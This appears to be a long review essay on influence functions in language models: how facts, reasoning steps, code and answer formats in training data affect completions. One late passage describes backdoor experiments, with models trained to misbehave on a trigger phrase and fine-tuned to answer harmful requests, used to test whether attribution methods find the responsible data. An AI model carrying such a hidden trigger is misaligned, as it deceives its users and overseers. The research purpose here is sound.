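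They are also a small part of the top 100. Across the 2,000 places for the twenty queries, they appear 38 times (1.9%) for the 7B model and 51 times (2.6%) for the 35B. The researchers found these documents by hand and may have missed some, but most of the top documents must be related to slope questions in other ways.

To find out how, the researchers paired each reasoning query with each of its top 500 documents, making 10,000 pairs per task. They then asked Command R+ to label each pair from a list, allowing it to choose several labels.

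- For arithmetic, it chose "similar arithmetic operations on other numbers" 4,691 times, "code that contains arithmetic" 4,038 times and "similar arithmetic operations on similar numbers" 2,246 times.
- For the 7B's slope queries, it chose similar operations on similar numbers 7,312 times, code that calculates the slope between two points 1,633 times, and maths that does so 2,490 times.
- For linear equations, it chose "math that contains linear equations but they are not solved" 13,434 times (some pairs received the label more than once) and maths that solves an equation of the right form only 2,415 times.

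The arithmetic counts support the procedural explanation, because documents that use other numbers can't provide the results. The slope counts are ambiguous, since the label for similar numbers also covers identical ones. For linear equations, the documents mostly lack the procedure, and the correlations are hardly higher than among the controls. Neither kind of evidence therefore shows that the 35B model learned to solve equations from worked solutions.

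The labels have two limitations. Ruis and colleagues discarded the label for explicit reasoning steps because Command R+ applied it to almost everything, including documents without such steps. They also report no counts for random documents or for the control queries, so it is unclear how often Command R+ would give these labels to any set of mathematical pages.

### Where the influential documents come from

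The researchers also calculated a multiplier for each source by dividing its share of the top-ranked documents by its share of the pretraining data. A source that makes up 1% of the data and 50% of the top 50 documents has a multiplier of 50, while random selection would give about 1.

For reasoning queries, StackExchange has the highest multiplier in the top 50, at 50 for the 7B model and 62 for the 35B. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on programming, mathematics and many other subjects. A multiplier of 62 means it makes up at most 1/62 of the data, or 1.6%. Math & Trivia is second, with 24 and 21. For factual queries, Math & Trivia has the highest multipliers, 27 and 16, followed by Wikipedia with 5 and 6.

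Code from other sources matters more further down the reasoning rankings. Between the top 5,000 and the top 50,000, its multiplier is around 2, compared with 0.5 for factual queries. Because a source's name doesn't guarantee its contents, the researchers also classified the 500 documents that appeared most often among the 5,000 most influential for the 7B model's reasoning queries. The large majority contained code, compared with a small fraction of the documents in three random sets of 500.

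The documents at the bottom of the rankings, which make the completions less likely, come from almost the same mix of sources as those at the top. StackExchange, Math & Trivia, code and arXiv papers are all overrepresented there too, and the 500 documents that appear most often are again mostly code. The prevalence of code at the top is therefore not enough to show that code helps models reason.

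This is expected, because the score for a document and a query is close to zero when they depend on unrelated aspects of the model. A page about gardening will usually have little effect on a slope calculation. A program that divides one difference by another has much more in common with the calculation, and may raise the probability of the completion or lower it, for example by making different notation more likely. The multipliers therefore show which kinds of text affect these completions most, but not whether the total effect is good. Experiments that vary the amount of code in pretraining measure that more directly.

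StackExchange and code are also overrepresented in the rankings for the reasoning control queries, where the prompt already gives the slope or the number of marbles, so some of their prominence must come from the subject or style of the text. The main queries and the controls differ most clearly in other sources. ArXiv is less prominent for the reasoning controls than for the main reasoning queries, and Wikipedia is less prominent for the factual controls, which ask about fictional places. Ruis and colleagues tentatively suggest that these two sources may be the ones that contribute to reasoning and recall themselves.

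### Whether the answers to steps rank higher than chance

If the model were retrieving the answers to the steps, documents containing those answers should be influential, whether or not the answers to all of a query's steps appear together. To check that these answers were in the sample, the researchers searched a random subset of the 5 million documents with keywords and Command R+. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found the answer to a step in documents outside the top 500. For example, a list of number puzzle solutions that contains 5 + 4 = 9 ranks 2,140th for (5 + 4) × 2. For one query, they found the answers to both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st, the second of which is close to the most negative end of the ranking.

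An appendix to the paper combines the results of this search with those from the top of the rankings:

| Model and type of answer | Documents found | At the top of the ranking | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, facts | 73 | 35 | 38 |
| 7B, reasoning steps | 43 | 9 | 34 |
| 35B, facts | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| 35B, reasoning steps | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The 21% in the second row depends on how many documents the researchers searched outside the top 500. They examined the whole top 500 for every query, but only a subset of the rest, whose size they don't give. If that subset had been twice as large, they would have found roughly twice as many documents with step answers in it, and the 21% would have fallen to about 12%. The figure is therefore not the share of all documents with step answers that are highly influential. The appendix also describes the top as 0.02% of the data, which would be 1,000 documents,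 although the top 500 is 0.01%.

For both models, documents that contain the answer to a step almost certainly rank higher than documents chosen at random. If containing the answer made no difference, one such document in 10,000 would reach the top 500 for its query. For nine to get there by chance, the sample would need about 90,000 of them, or one in every 56 documents (one in every 111 with a cut-off of 1,000). It is hard to believe that they are so common in a corpus made up mostly of web pages and news, since only about a hundred particular calculations count.

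This doesn't establish retrieval, because comparing the top documents with random ones is too weak a test. The top documents for an arithmetic query are full of simple calculations, and some will include the right one by chance. A fairer test would compare how often the top documents for (5 − 3) × 12 contain 5 − 3 = 2 with how often they contain a step from another query, such as 7 − 4 = 3. If the two were equally common, the right step would be there only because the documents contain a lot of arithmetic. The researchers don't report this comparison.

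The table does allow a comparison between facts and steps. If the wider search covered the same subset for both and was equally thorough, its unknown size cancels out. For the 7B model, 35 documents with factual answers are at the top for every 38 found elsewhere, compared with 9 for every 34 for steps. A document with the answer to a fact would then be about 3.5 times as likely to reach the top as a document with the answer to a step. For the 35B model the ratio is between 5 and 6, but it depends on only five documents found elsewhere. So answers matter less for reasoning than for facts, by a factor of a few. These counts alone don't fully support Ruis and colleagues' description of the models' approach as "unlike retrieval". The documents that contain a method but no usable results support it better.

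The researchers are more careful in parts of their discussion. They accept that models may memorize answers to reasoning questions that appear often enough in training, and claim only that a model can, in principle, produce its reasoning steps by combining what it learned from procedurally related documents.

### Documents outside the sample

The documents the models depend on most for reasoning may still be outside the 2.5 billion tokens the researchers sampled. Their findings about the top documents are relevant to their replies to this objection.

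Ruis and colleagues cite the relevance of the top documents, but the top documents in any large sample would look relevant even if better ones existed outside it. They also cite the low ranks of many step answers. This is stronger evidence, but it holds mainly for arithmetic. For slopes and linear equations together, the wider search found answers to only three steps outside the top 500. The evidence for procedural documents is strongest for slopes, where the researchers had the fewest chances to see an available answer go unused.

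They also reply that the control queries don't show the same results. The controls do differ from the slope queries in their correlations, but not in the prominence of StackExchange and code.

The researchers argue that small sums are too common to require rare documents. This is persuasive for 7 − 4, but less so for the larger numbers in the slope queries. If the sample were one four-hundredth of the corpus, a subtraction that appears 400 times in the corpus would appear about once in the sample. A model might well memorize something it has seen 400 times, and the researchers would have a single document from which to detect it.

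Later work still relies on samples. *Capabilibara*, a 2026 study of Olmo 3, scored about 5.7 million of 1.26 billion documents. It drew up to 10,000 from each of 576 combinations of topic and format, so uncommon kinds of text are well represented, but any given document is probably missing.

Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly in their tests on facts. They scored a fixed sample of 5 million sentences plus every training sentence they had identified as containing the fact in question. Researchers could do the same for 47 − 28 = 19 by finding the documents that contain it in the full corpus and scoring them alongside the sample. If those documents still ranked low for the slope query that needs this subtraction, sampling could not explain the low ranking. To rule out repetition as well, researchers would have to score the copies as a group.

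## Influence studies of other models and other kinds of reasoning

The 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues covers two closed models from one company and three kinds of school maths question. Other researchers have calculated influence scores for models with 14 million to 52 billion parameters, on tasks ranging from completing a computer program to answering questions about everyday social situations. Most of them were asking different questions, so their results bear on only parts of what Ruis and colleagues found.

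### Word problems and code at different model sizes

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scaled up influence functions and compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They found that the most influential text for the smallest model tends to share words with the query, while for the largest it more often shares a theme or a method.

In one of their queries, a primary-school word problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 24 = 72. For the 810-million-parameter model, the researchers skipped five sequences that merely repeat words such as "add". The next sequence comes from a lawsuit over an elevator accident and discusses whether the clips on the machinery counted as safety devices. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence solves a trigonometry problem. The second explains why people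 have fewer friends, on average, than their friends do, by adding up the friends of four girls and dividing. Its sums differ from those in the query, so it looks like an example of procedural knowledge, but it also repeats the query's word "friends".

The coding example is more convincing. The query is a Python program for binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Grosse and colleagues replaced the variable names with single letters to remove obvious clues. For the smallest model, they show an influential sequence that repeats the letters A, B and C. For the largest, they show a binary search in Java with ordinary names such as "left" and "right". It solves a slightly different problem, finding where a number should go if it isn't in the list, so it shares mainly the algorithm with the query. They chose this sequence because it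 was interesting, and it ranked third after they filtered out likely errors. The two ranked above it contain if-else statements and a sorting algorithm. The top 100 sequences for the smallest model also include real code, though it is less closely related to the query.

A translation test gives better evidence that larger models rely on more than shared words. The researchers took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, one about shutting down an AI assistant and the other a simple factual completion. They then measured the influence of those sequences on Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. The influence was almost zero in the smallest model but grew with model size. Neither query involves maths, so the test supports the general finding about abstraction but doesn't show that it holds for calculation. The abstraction is also limited, because a sequence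 had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

For simple facts, model size mattered less. One query pairs the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". For queries like this, the top 100 sequences often contained the answer at every model size. Together with the maths and coding examples, this resembles the contrast that Ruis and colleagues later reported. However, Grosse and colleagues described examples and did not count how often the answers to reasoning steps appeared.

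They also found that, in the 52-billion-parameter model, influence on simple facts and memorized quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on maths and code in the middle layers. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers. The pattern may depend more on how a training sequence matches the query than on the kind of task. When the researchers used only the middle layers for the inflation query, the top sequence discussed several economic indicators but did not mention the Consumer Price Index.

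### Social and scientific reasoning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's pretraining data are public, so researchers can study which parts of the corpus support which abilities. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for the 7-billion-parameter model in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, using four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two, both from a collection of exam questions called MMLU, test knowledge of the social sciences and of STEM subjects.

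The sample matches the one in *Capabilibara*, with 5,678,621 documents (10.5 billion tokens) spread over 576 bins. Each bin combines one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. The researchers scored the documents with TrackStar, a method Chang and colleagues developed to trace facts. It compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature and scales them to the same length. Like Ruis and colleagues, the researchers took document gradients from the base model and query gradients from a version trained to follow instructions, but they also included the attention layers.

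For each benchmark, they averaged the scores in each bin and standardized the 576 averages, so a bin with a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean. Documentation, a format that includes manuals, technical references and some source code, has the highest average score for ARC-Challenge (1.97), MMLU STEM (2.29) and MMLU Social Sciences (2.40). For SocialIQA, the highest-scoring format is customer support (1.07), followed by documentation (0.44). Literature and social life score above average for SocialIQA but below average for the other three benchmarks.

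One bin has a large effect on these results. Customer support pages about literature, which are mostly short questions and answers from book clubs, score 16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.31 for MMLU Social Sciences and −5.75 for MMLU STEM. Each topic's score is an average over 24 formats, so this bin alone adds 0.67 (16/24) to literature's SocialIQA score. Bin scores are averages per document, and the full corpus contains only about 34,000 documents of this kind, so a high score doesn't mean the bin contributed much to the model overall.

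Other results suggest a lot of noise. The highest-scoring bin for MMLU STEM is user reviews of adult content, just ahead of academic writing on science and technology. Four of the top 20 bins are spam or advertising.

The study does not find a general division between reasoning and knowledge. SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins correlate at most 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, whose scores correlate with one another at between 0.53 and 0.86. ARC-Challenge is a reasoning benchmark, but it draws on much the same bins as the knowledge benchmarks.

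Matlin and colleagues instead emphasize their finding that social and STEM benchmarks differ more for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest topic difference is 0.91 for the reasoning pair and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. The 0.91 difference is in literature and comes mostly from the book-club bin. The next largest difference in the reasoning pair is 0.67, but that pair still has more topics with large differences than the knowledge pair.

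Reasoning and knowledge do differ when the researchers separate the questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. The book-club bin has the largest difference in favour of correct answers on both reasoning benchmarks (13.1 for SocialIQA and 6.0 for ARC-Challenge) and the largest in favour of wrong answers on both knowledge benchmarks (about 2.2). But this is only one bin, and for ARC-Challenge it scores below average even on correct answers (−0.8, compared with −6.8 on wrong ones).

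The study's design prevents it from testing the 2024 findings. Each query contains only a question and its correct answer, with no reasoning trace, so the scores cannot show what the model relied on for intermediate steps. The researchers averaged the query gradients for each benchmark before scoring documents, so individual questions cannot be compared. Standardizing the scores also removes any difference in the size of influence between facts and reasoning.

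The study also can't test the claim about code. Its topics and formats come from a scheme for classifying web pages, which doesn't suit code, so the researchers left Stack-Edu (educational code), FineMath (maths), arXiv and Wikipedia out of the bins. These sources make up about 13% of the documents. The bins include web pages about software development, which score higher for the STEM benchmark in both pairs. But these pages include tutorials, company profiles and advertising as well as code, so they are a poor substitute for the missing sources.

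### Forgetting influential documents

To test whether the scores identify documents that matter, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which is further training meant to undo the effect of chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they made the base model unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark and, in a separate matched run, 200 random documents from the same topic. They did every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 comparisons per benchmark.

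| Benchmark | Ability tested | Median extra loss of accuracy from influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | 1.6 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | STEM reasoning | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| MMLU STEM | STEM knowledge | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |

The result is clear only for SocialIQA, where the model's accuracy was 80.3% before unlearning. For MMLU STEM, the difference is statistically significant on one test but not on another. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less harm than unlearning random ones. Matlin and colleagues therefore call the validation partial. The benchmark closest to the questions in the 2024 study is one of those for which the validation fails.

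They also checked whether the damage was specific to the intended benchmark, by dividing the accuracy lost on that benchmark by the average accuracy lost on the other three. A ratio above 1 means the intended benchmark lost more than that average. With two different ways of choosing the documents to unlearn, the ratios were 2.17 and 1.43 for SocialIQA, 1.45 and 0.62 for MMLU STEM, and 0.15 and 0.77 for MMLU Social Sciences. ARC-Challenge lost so little accuracy that its ratios mean little.

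Even for SocialIQA, the comparison with random documents shows only that the ranking within a topic is informative, because both runs in each pair use documents from the same topic. It does not show that the model depends more on literature than on, say, travel. Another set of runs comes closer to testing whether some topics matter more than others, by making the model unlearn 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. Unlearning documents about education and jobs did the most harm on average, lowering scores by 2.7 points on SocialIQA, 2.6 on MMLU Social Sciences and 1.0 on each of the other two benchmarks. But unlearning random documents from the whole corpus did about as much harm as many of the single-topic runs, and more than most of them on ARC-Challenge. This makes it hard to separate the effect of most topics from the general damage that unlearning causes.

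In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues treat unlearning as an imperfect proxy for changing the training data. A model can recover suppressed behaviour after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage related knowledge. They recommend using it only to screen candidates, which researchers should then test by retraining or continued pretraining.

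### Tracing a copying mechanism to its training data

Retraining is more practical for small models. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used it in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* to study how training data affect particular components of a model. They looked at two kinds of attention head, the units that make up attention layers. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. A previous-token head passes information from each token to the next, which helps induction heads find the earlier match.

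Chen and colleagues replaced the log-probability of a completion in the influence formula with a measure of how well a head performs its function, and used only that head's parameters. They applied this method to four models with 14 million to 160 million parameters from the Pythia family, whose training data is public. The heads form during a short period of training. The researchers scored every training sequence from that period, so they did not risk missing rare but important ones, as the 2024 study might have.

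The highest-scoring sequences are very repetitive. They include XML files with many repeated tags, LaTeX source, program code, database records, and a meaningless string that repeats the letters "Aczg". Sequences that score high for one induction head also tend to score high for other induction heads, but not for heads of other kinds.

Chen and colleagues then reran the relevant part of training with the original data order and random seeds. Removing the most influential sequences (at most 10% of the total) made the heads form later or less strongly, and adding extra copies of those sequences made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences made almost no difference.

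The runs ended with similar head scores whichever sequences the researchers removed or repeated. The induction score even rose when they excluded 95% of the sequences in the period. The influential sequences therefore affect how fast the heads form, but a model can learn the mechanism from almost any large body of ordinary text. The procedural hypothesis describes this kind of learning, in which many documents contribute to one reusable skill and none is essential.

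The documents' content seems to matter little. The researchers had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential sequences for the smallest model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to training raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with patterns from the smallest model's influential sequences, but only to 0.521 with patterns from the larger model's own. The added text caused no noticeable loss in general language modelling or factual recall.

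Changes in the induction heads also accompanied changes in a common measure of learning from context, which is how much better the models predicted tokens late in a text than early ones. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support learning from context, though they acknowledge that the same data may have affected both through some other factor.

These experiments give stronger causal evidence than the unlearning tests because they change the pretraining data. But they involve copying rather than arithmetic, and the models are far too small to work through a slope problem reliably. Chen and colleagues also scored training data for Olmo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models. Slope questions do involve some copying, since the model has to move the coordinates from the prompt into the formula. If XML or code helps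 with this step by strengthening attention heads, Ruis and colleagues would have missed the effect because they held the attention layers fixed.

Removing influential documents doesn't always have such a clear effect. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Success with one well-defined attention head is therefore only limited evidence that influence scores are reliable for a broad behaviour such as reasoning.

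### Which 2024 findings have support elsewhere

Nobody seems to have published an open-model replication of the full 2024 comparison between facts and reasoning. The other influence studies support some of its findings but don't test the most important ones.

| Finding of the 2024 study | Evidence from other influence studies | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on a completion is spread over many documents | Grosse and colleagues found this earlier in other models | Yes |
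| Top documents for factual queries often contain the answer | Grosse and colleagues report the same for simple facts, without counts | In part |
| Top documents for reasoning queries rarely contain the answers to the steps | A few examples from Grosse and colleagues fit | No |
| The same documents influence many questions that use one method | None | No |
| Single documents have less influence on reasoning than on facts | None; Matlin and colleagues standardized their scores | No |
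| Code is overrepresented among the influential documents for reasoning | None; Matlin and colleagues left the main code source out of their bins | No |

The two rows with some support rely on studies that are not fully independent. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. used the same approximation and left out the attention layers, and Juhan Bae co-wrote both papers. An error in the method could therefore affect both sets of results.

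It is also unclear how model size affects the strength of influence. Ruis and colleagues found higher positive scores in their larger model, especially for facts. In the examples from Grosse and colleagues, the scores are lower in the larger model: 0.081 compared with 0.411 for Natalia's clips, 0.015 compared with 0.149 for binary search, and 0.055 compared with 0.122 for inflation. These scores are for individual documents that the researchers selected, and they are not divided by information content, so they neither contradict nor support the averages from Ruis and colleagues.

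The closest evidence on code comes from continued training rather than influence functions. In *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data* (2024), Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues continued training a model on separate subsets of its pretraining data and measured the effect on arithmetic and word problems. They found that maths data improved simple arithmetic but did not fully account for the model's ability to reason step by step. Code helped with step-by-step reasoning but made arithmetic worse, which is consistent with the 2024 finding that code is common among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. However, continued training shows what a model can still gain from a subset, which may differ from what it learned from the same data the first time. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses influence functions,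 but on fine-tuning data.

Researchers could attempt a replication with Olmo 3's corpus, which includes the code and maths collections that the bins left out. They could score slope questions one at a time against a sample that contains those collections. This would take a lot of compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 hours on high-end GPUs for their whole project, including the unlearning runs. A replication with the same kind of score would show whether the pattern recurs, but not whether the high-scoring documents taught the model the method.

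Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test of whether influence scores identify the training sentences from which a model learns grammar and facts. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a given property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the property, they checked whether influence scores picked out the removed sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property.

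This design would be difficult to apply to reasoning. It requires a property that researchers can filter out and that a model learns from specific examples. The procedural hypothesis holds that models instead learn methods such as finding a slope from many examples in combination. Researchers could remove every page that mentions slopes, but the model might still work out the method from subtraction, division and algebra elsewhere in the corpus. If it did, there would be no definite set of removed documents that the influence scores should recover.

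## Whether influence scores track procedure or surface format

A document can get a high influence score for a question about the slope of a line because it shows the method or because its layout resembles the model's answer. In ordinary text the two usually occur together, since worked solutions tend to look alike. To separate their effects, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

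### The same questions in seven answer formats

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this for fine-tuning examples in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took questions from TriviaQA (factual recall), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (primary-school maths), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting what a program outputs). They rewrote each of these five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which produced 35 datasets in three classes of format. In two formats the answer is a judgement (True/False or Yes/No), in four it is a choice between options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4, and in one it is a short record in JSON, a notation for structured data.

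For 64 examples from each dataset, the researchers calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that two answers would not look similar just because they contained the same token. They measured the cosine between the gradients of examples from different datasets. The cosine is 1 if two examples would push the model's parameters in the same direction, and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

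Noise in individual gradients lowers these cosines, so the researchers corrected for it. Suppose the average cosine between examples is 0.2 within each of two datasets and 0.08 across them. The corrected alignment is then 0.08 / √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.4. On this scale, a dataset's alignment with itself is 1.

| What two datasets share | Pairs of datasets | Corrected alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Format class, but not the benchmark | 210 | About 0.4 |
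| Benchmark, but not the format class | 70 | About 0 |
| Neither | 280 | −0.001 |

The first two alignments are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The ordering was the same at OLMo checkpoints from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens into pretraining, and after each later training stage. A maths question and a trivia question that both end in "B" therefore have more similar gradients than two versions of the same maths question, one ending in "B" and the other in "True".

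Kim and colleagues conclude that answer format, not task content, governs gradient similarity. However, an alignment of 0.4 is well below 1. If two datasets shared only a format component, it would account for about 40% of the squared length of each dataset's average direction. The other 60% would differ between datasets, and some of it may reflect the task. But any task information in the gradients seems to disappear when the format changes, because the same questions in another format class have an alignment of about zero.

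The design also removes most of what could reveal a shared procedure. None of the seven formats includes reasoning steps, so the answer to a GSM8K problem is a single label or a short record. The gradient for a label such as "B" has little to do with how to reach the answer. A slope completion includes the subtractions and division, so its gradient can more easily reflect the method. Changing the format can also change the task, since judging whether a proposed answer is true differs from producing one.

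### What a selection method chose

The researchers also looked at LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity to a target benchmark. Its developers, Xia and colleagues, say it finds examples of the reasoning skills the benchmark requires. For each of three target benchmarks, they had released the top-ranked 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. The pool contained no data from the three benchmarks themselves.

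For MMLU, whose answers are letters, LESS chose examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. It chose written-out reasoning at 2.4 times its share for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and short answers at 1.9 times their share for TydiQA, whose answers are short. Kim and colleagues labelled the formats with simple rules that agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. A broader definition of written-out reasoning lowers the BBH figure to 1.7 but doesn't change the pattern.

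Letter answers make up only 0.9% of the pool, so a 3.7-fold increase would bring them to about 3% of the MMLU selection. The share of long answers changes more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. Other brief answers, such as phrases and yes-or-no replies, must account for most of the difference. LESS may therefore be selecting for answer length as much as for multiple choice.

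A preference for matching formats can still be useful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores. They dispute only the inference that the selected examples teach the relevant skill.

### How far the result applies to the 2024 study

Ruis and colleagues scored pretraining documents rather than fine-tuning examples, and used EK-FAC to correct the scores for curvature. Their control queries on similar topics mostly lacked the correlations they found among slope questions. Kim and colleagues describe the influence of pretraining documents as a different object of study from their own.

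This reply works better for the top-ranked documents than for the correlations between queries. A JavaScript function that calculates a slope does not look like a numbered explanation in English, so layout alone cannot easily explain why the function ranks in the top 100. The function does contain the slope formula, and this shared notation may raise its rank, but the formula is also part of the procedure.

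The correlations are much closer to what Kim and colleagues measured. Let a and b be the gradients of two completions, and let C be the matrix that describes how document gradients vary and vary together. Each document's score for the first query is its gradient multiplied by −aᵀH⁻¹, and likewise for the second query with b. Across all the documents, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

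aᵀH⁻¹CH⁻¹b / √(aᵀH⁻¹CH⁻¹a · bᵀH⁻¹CH⁻¹b)

For a model that predicts its training text well, C is roughly proportional to H. The expression then simplifies to aᵀH⁻¹b / √(aᵀH⁻¹a · bᵀH⁻¹b), which is the cosine between the two completions' gradients after a correction for curvature. The pretraining documents only help determine the weight of each direction. A correlation of 0.89 therefore mainly shows that two completions have similar gradients, which could be because they share a method, a layout or both.

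The curvature correction might reduce the effect of layout, because line breaks and stock phrases occur throughout a corpus, so changing how the model handles them would worsen many predictions. Nobody seems to have repeated the 35-dataset experiment with EK-FAC, so the size of any reduction is unknown. The correction did not remove the effect in the 2024 study, where two slope queries with the same method and the same answer correlated at only 0.55 when their line breaks differed.

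Another study found that surface features affected EK-FAC scores for pretraining documents. Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a small Pythia model to its pretraining documents, but removing the most influential tenth of them had little effect. Matlin and colleagues report that removing half of the documents cut toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%. Three things contributed to the scores: function words shared with the queries, isolated unusual tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and penalized dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during pretraining, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

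Researchers could try a similar subtraction for slopes. They could write a second version of a completion that keeps the same lines and numbers but divides the change in x by the change in y. Subtracting one gradient from the other would remove most of what the two have in common, including the layout. If the same documents still ranked high for many different slope questions, that would be much stronger evidence of procedural knowledge than the present correlations.

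### What the retraining checks showed

The test on DROP was one of three in which Ruis and colleagues removed high-ranking examples and fine-tuned a model again. In the first test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia articles. Removing the 300 most influential of 4,656 training examples raised perplexity to 23.05 with EK-FAC and 22.45 with gradient similarity, compared with 22.15 after random removal. In a second version of this test, they apparently kept only the highest-ranked examples. Fine-tuning on the top 50 gave a perplexity of 25.96 with EK-FAC and 26.73 with gradient similarity, compared with 27.40 with random examples.

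The other two tests measured accuracy, which matters more for reasoning but is harder to predict from a score based on probabilities. They used a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with 8,000 examples from DROP and 10,000 from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Each figure is the average of five fine-tuning runs, scored on 50 questions.

| Examples removed | Random | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
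|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| DROP, 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| DROP, 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| DROP, 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE, 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| RACE, 1,500 | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| RACE, 2,000 | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| RACE, 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Both rankings clearly identify DROP examples that matter, but EK-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity is less certain. After 2,000 examples are removed, the accuracies are 43% and 38%, a difference of two or three questions out of 50. The runs varied by 5 or 6 points, so the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Ruis and colleagues call the difference between the methods on DROP significant at every removal size except 1,000, but the spreads they report don't support that for 2,000.

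The RACE results offer some evidence that EK-FAC detects more than answer format. Every RACE answer is a single letter, so format cannot distinguish one training example from another. Yet removing the 2,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8 points more than removing random examples. The ranking could still have favoured particular letters.

None of the tests repeated pretraining or involved slopes or linear equations. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters more over longer training, which would explain why EK-FAC had a larger advantage on the Wikipedia articles (three passes through the data) than on DROP and RACE (one pass). They would like to see the same test on a subset of a 7B model's pretraining data but consider it extremely expensive.

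### A broader claim that influence functions fail

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly do not. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They then checked how often each method's top-ranked training example was of the kind they expected to matter.

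The researchers used three tasks to test representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts, against plain gradient similarity and two methods with a curvature correction (LiSSA and DataInf). In the first task, the model gave a harmful answer and each method had to find the harmful examples in the training data. In the second, each method had to match a test item to training items of the same class. In the third, the model had learned to misbehave when it saw a trigger phrase, and each method had to find the training examples with that trigger.

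| Task with Llama 2 | Three gradient methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same sentence transformation | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Same trigger, one in use | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Same trigger, five in use | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

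The arithmetic task is the closest to the 2024 questions because its answers include reasoning steps. On this task, the gradient methods did almost as well as representation similarity. Gradients could therefore reflect the type of calculation, but if problems of one type also have similar wording, matching the wording would be enough to produce this result. Plain gradient similarity did as well as the methods with a curvature correction, so the result does not show that the correction helps.

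Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first is that errors in approximating the inverse Hessian may leave a curvature-corrected score almost the same as gradient similarity. They argue that the Hessian H has low rank in models fine-tuned with LoRA, so the inverse of H + λI is close to I/λ, which treats all directions alike. But low rank doesn't guarantee this. The approximation holds in flat directions, but in a direction with curvature h, the correct weight is 1/(h + λ). If λ is 0.1 and h is 10, the correct weight is about 0.1, whereas I/λ gives 10, which is about 100 times too large.

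Their second reason is that developers cannot easily tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradient methods gave unstable results as training continued. This also applies to pretrained models.

The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't reliably correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 0.24% to 90.95%, while harmless fine-tuning barely changed it, yet both moved the parameters the same distance (0.13). However, an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, so two changes that cover the same distance can have very different scores.

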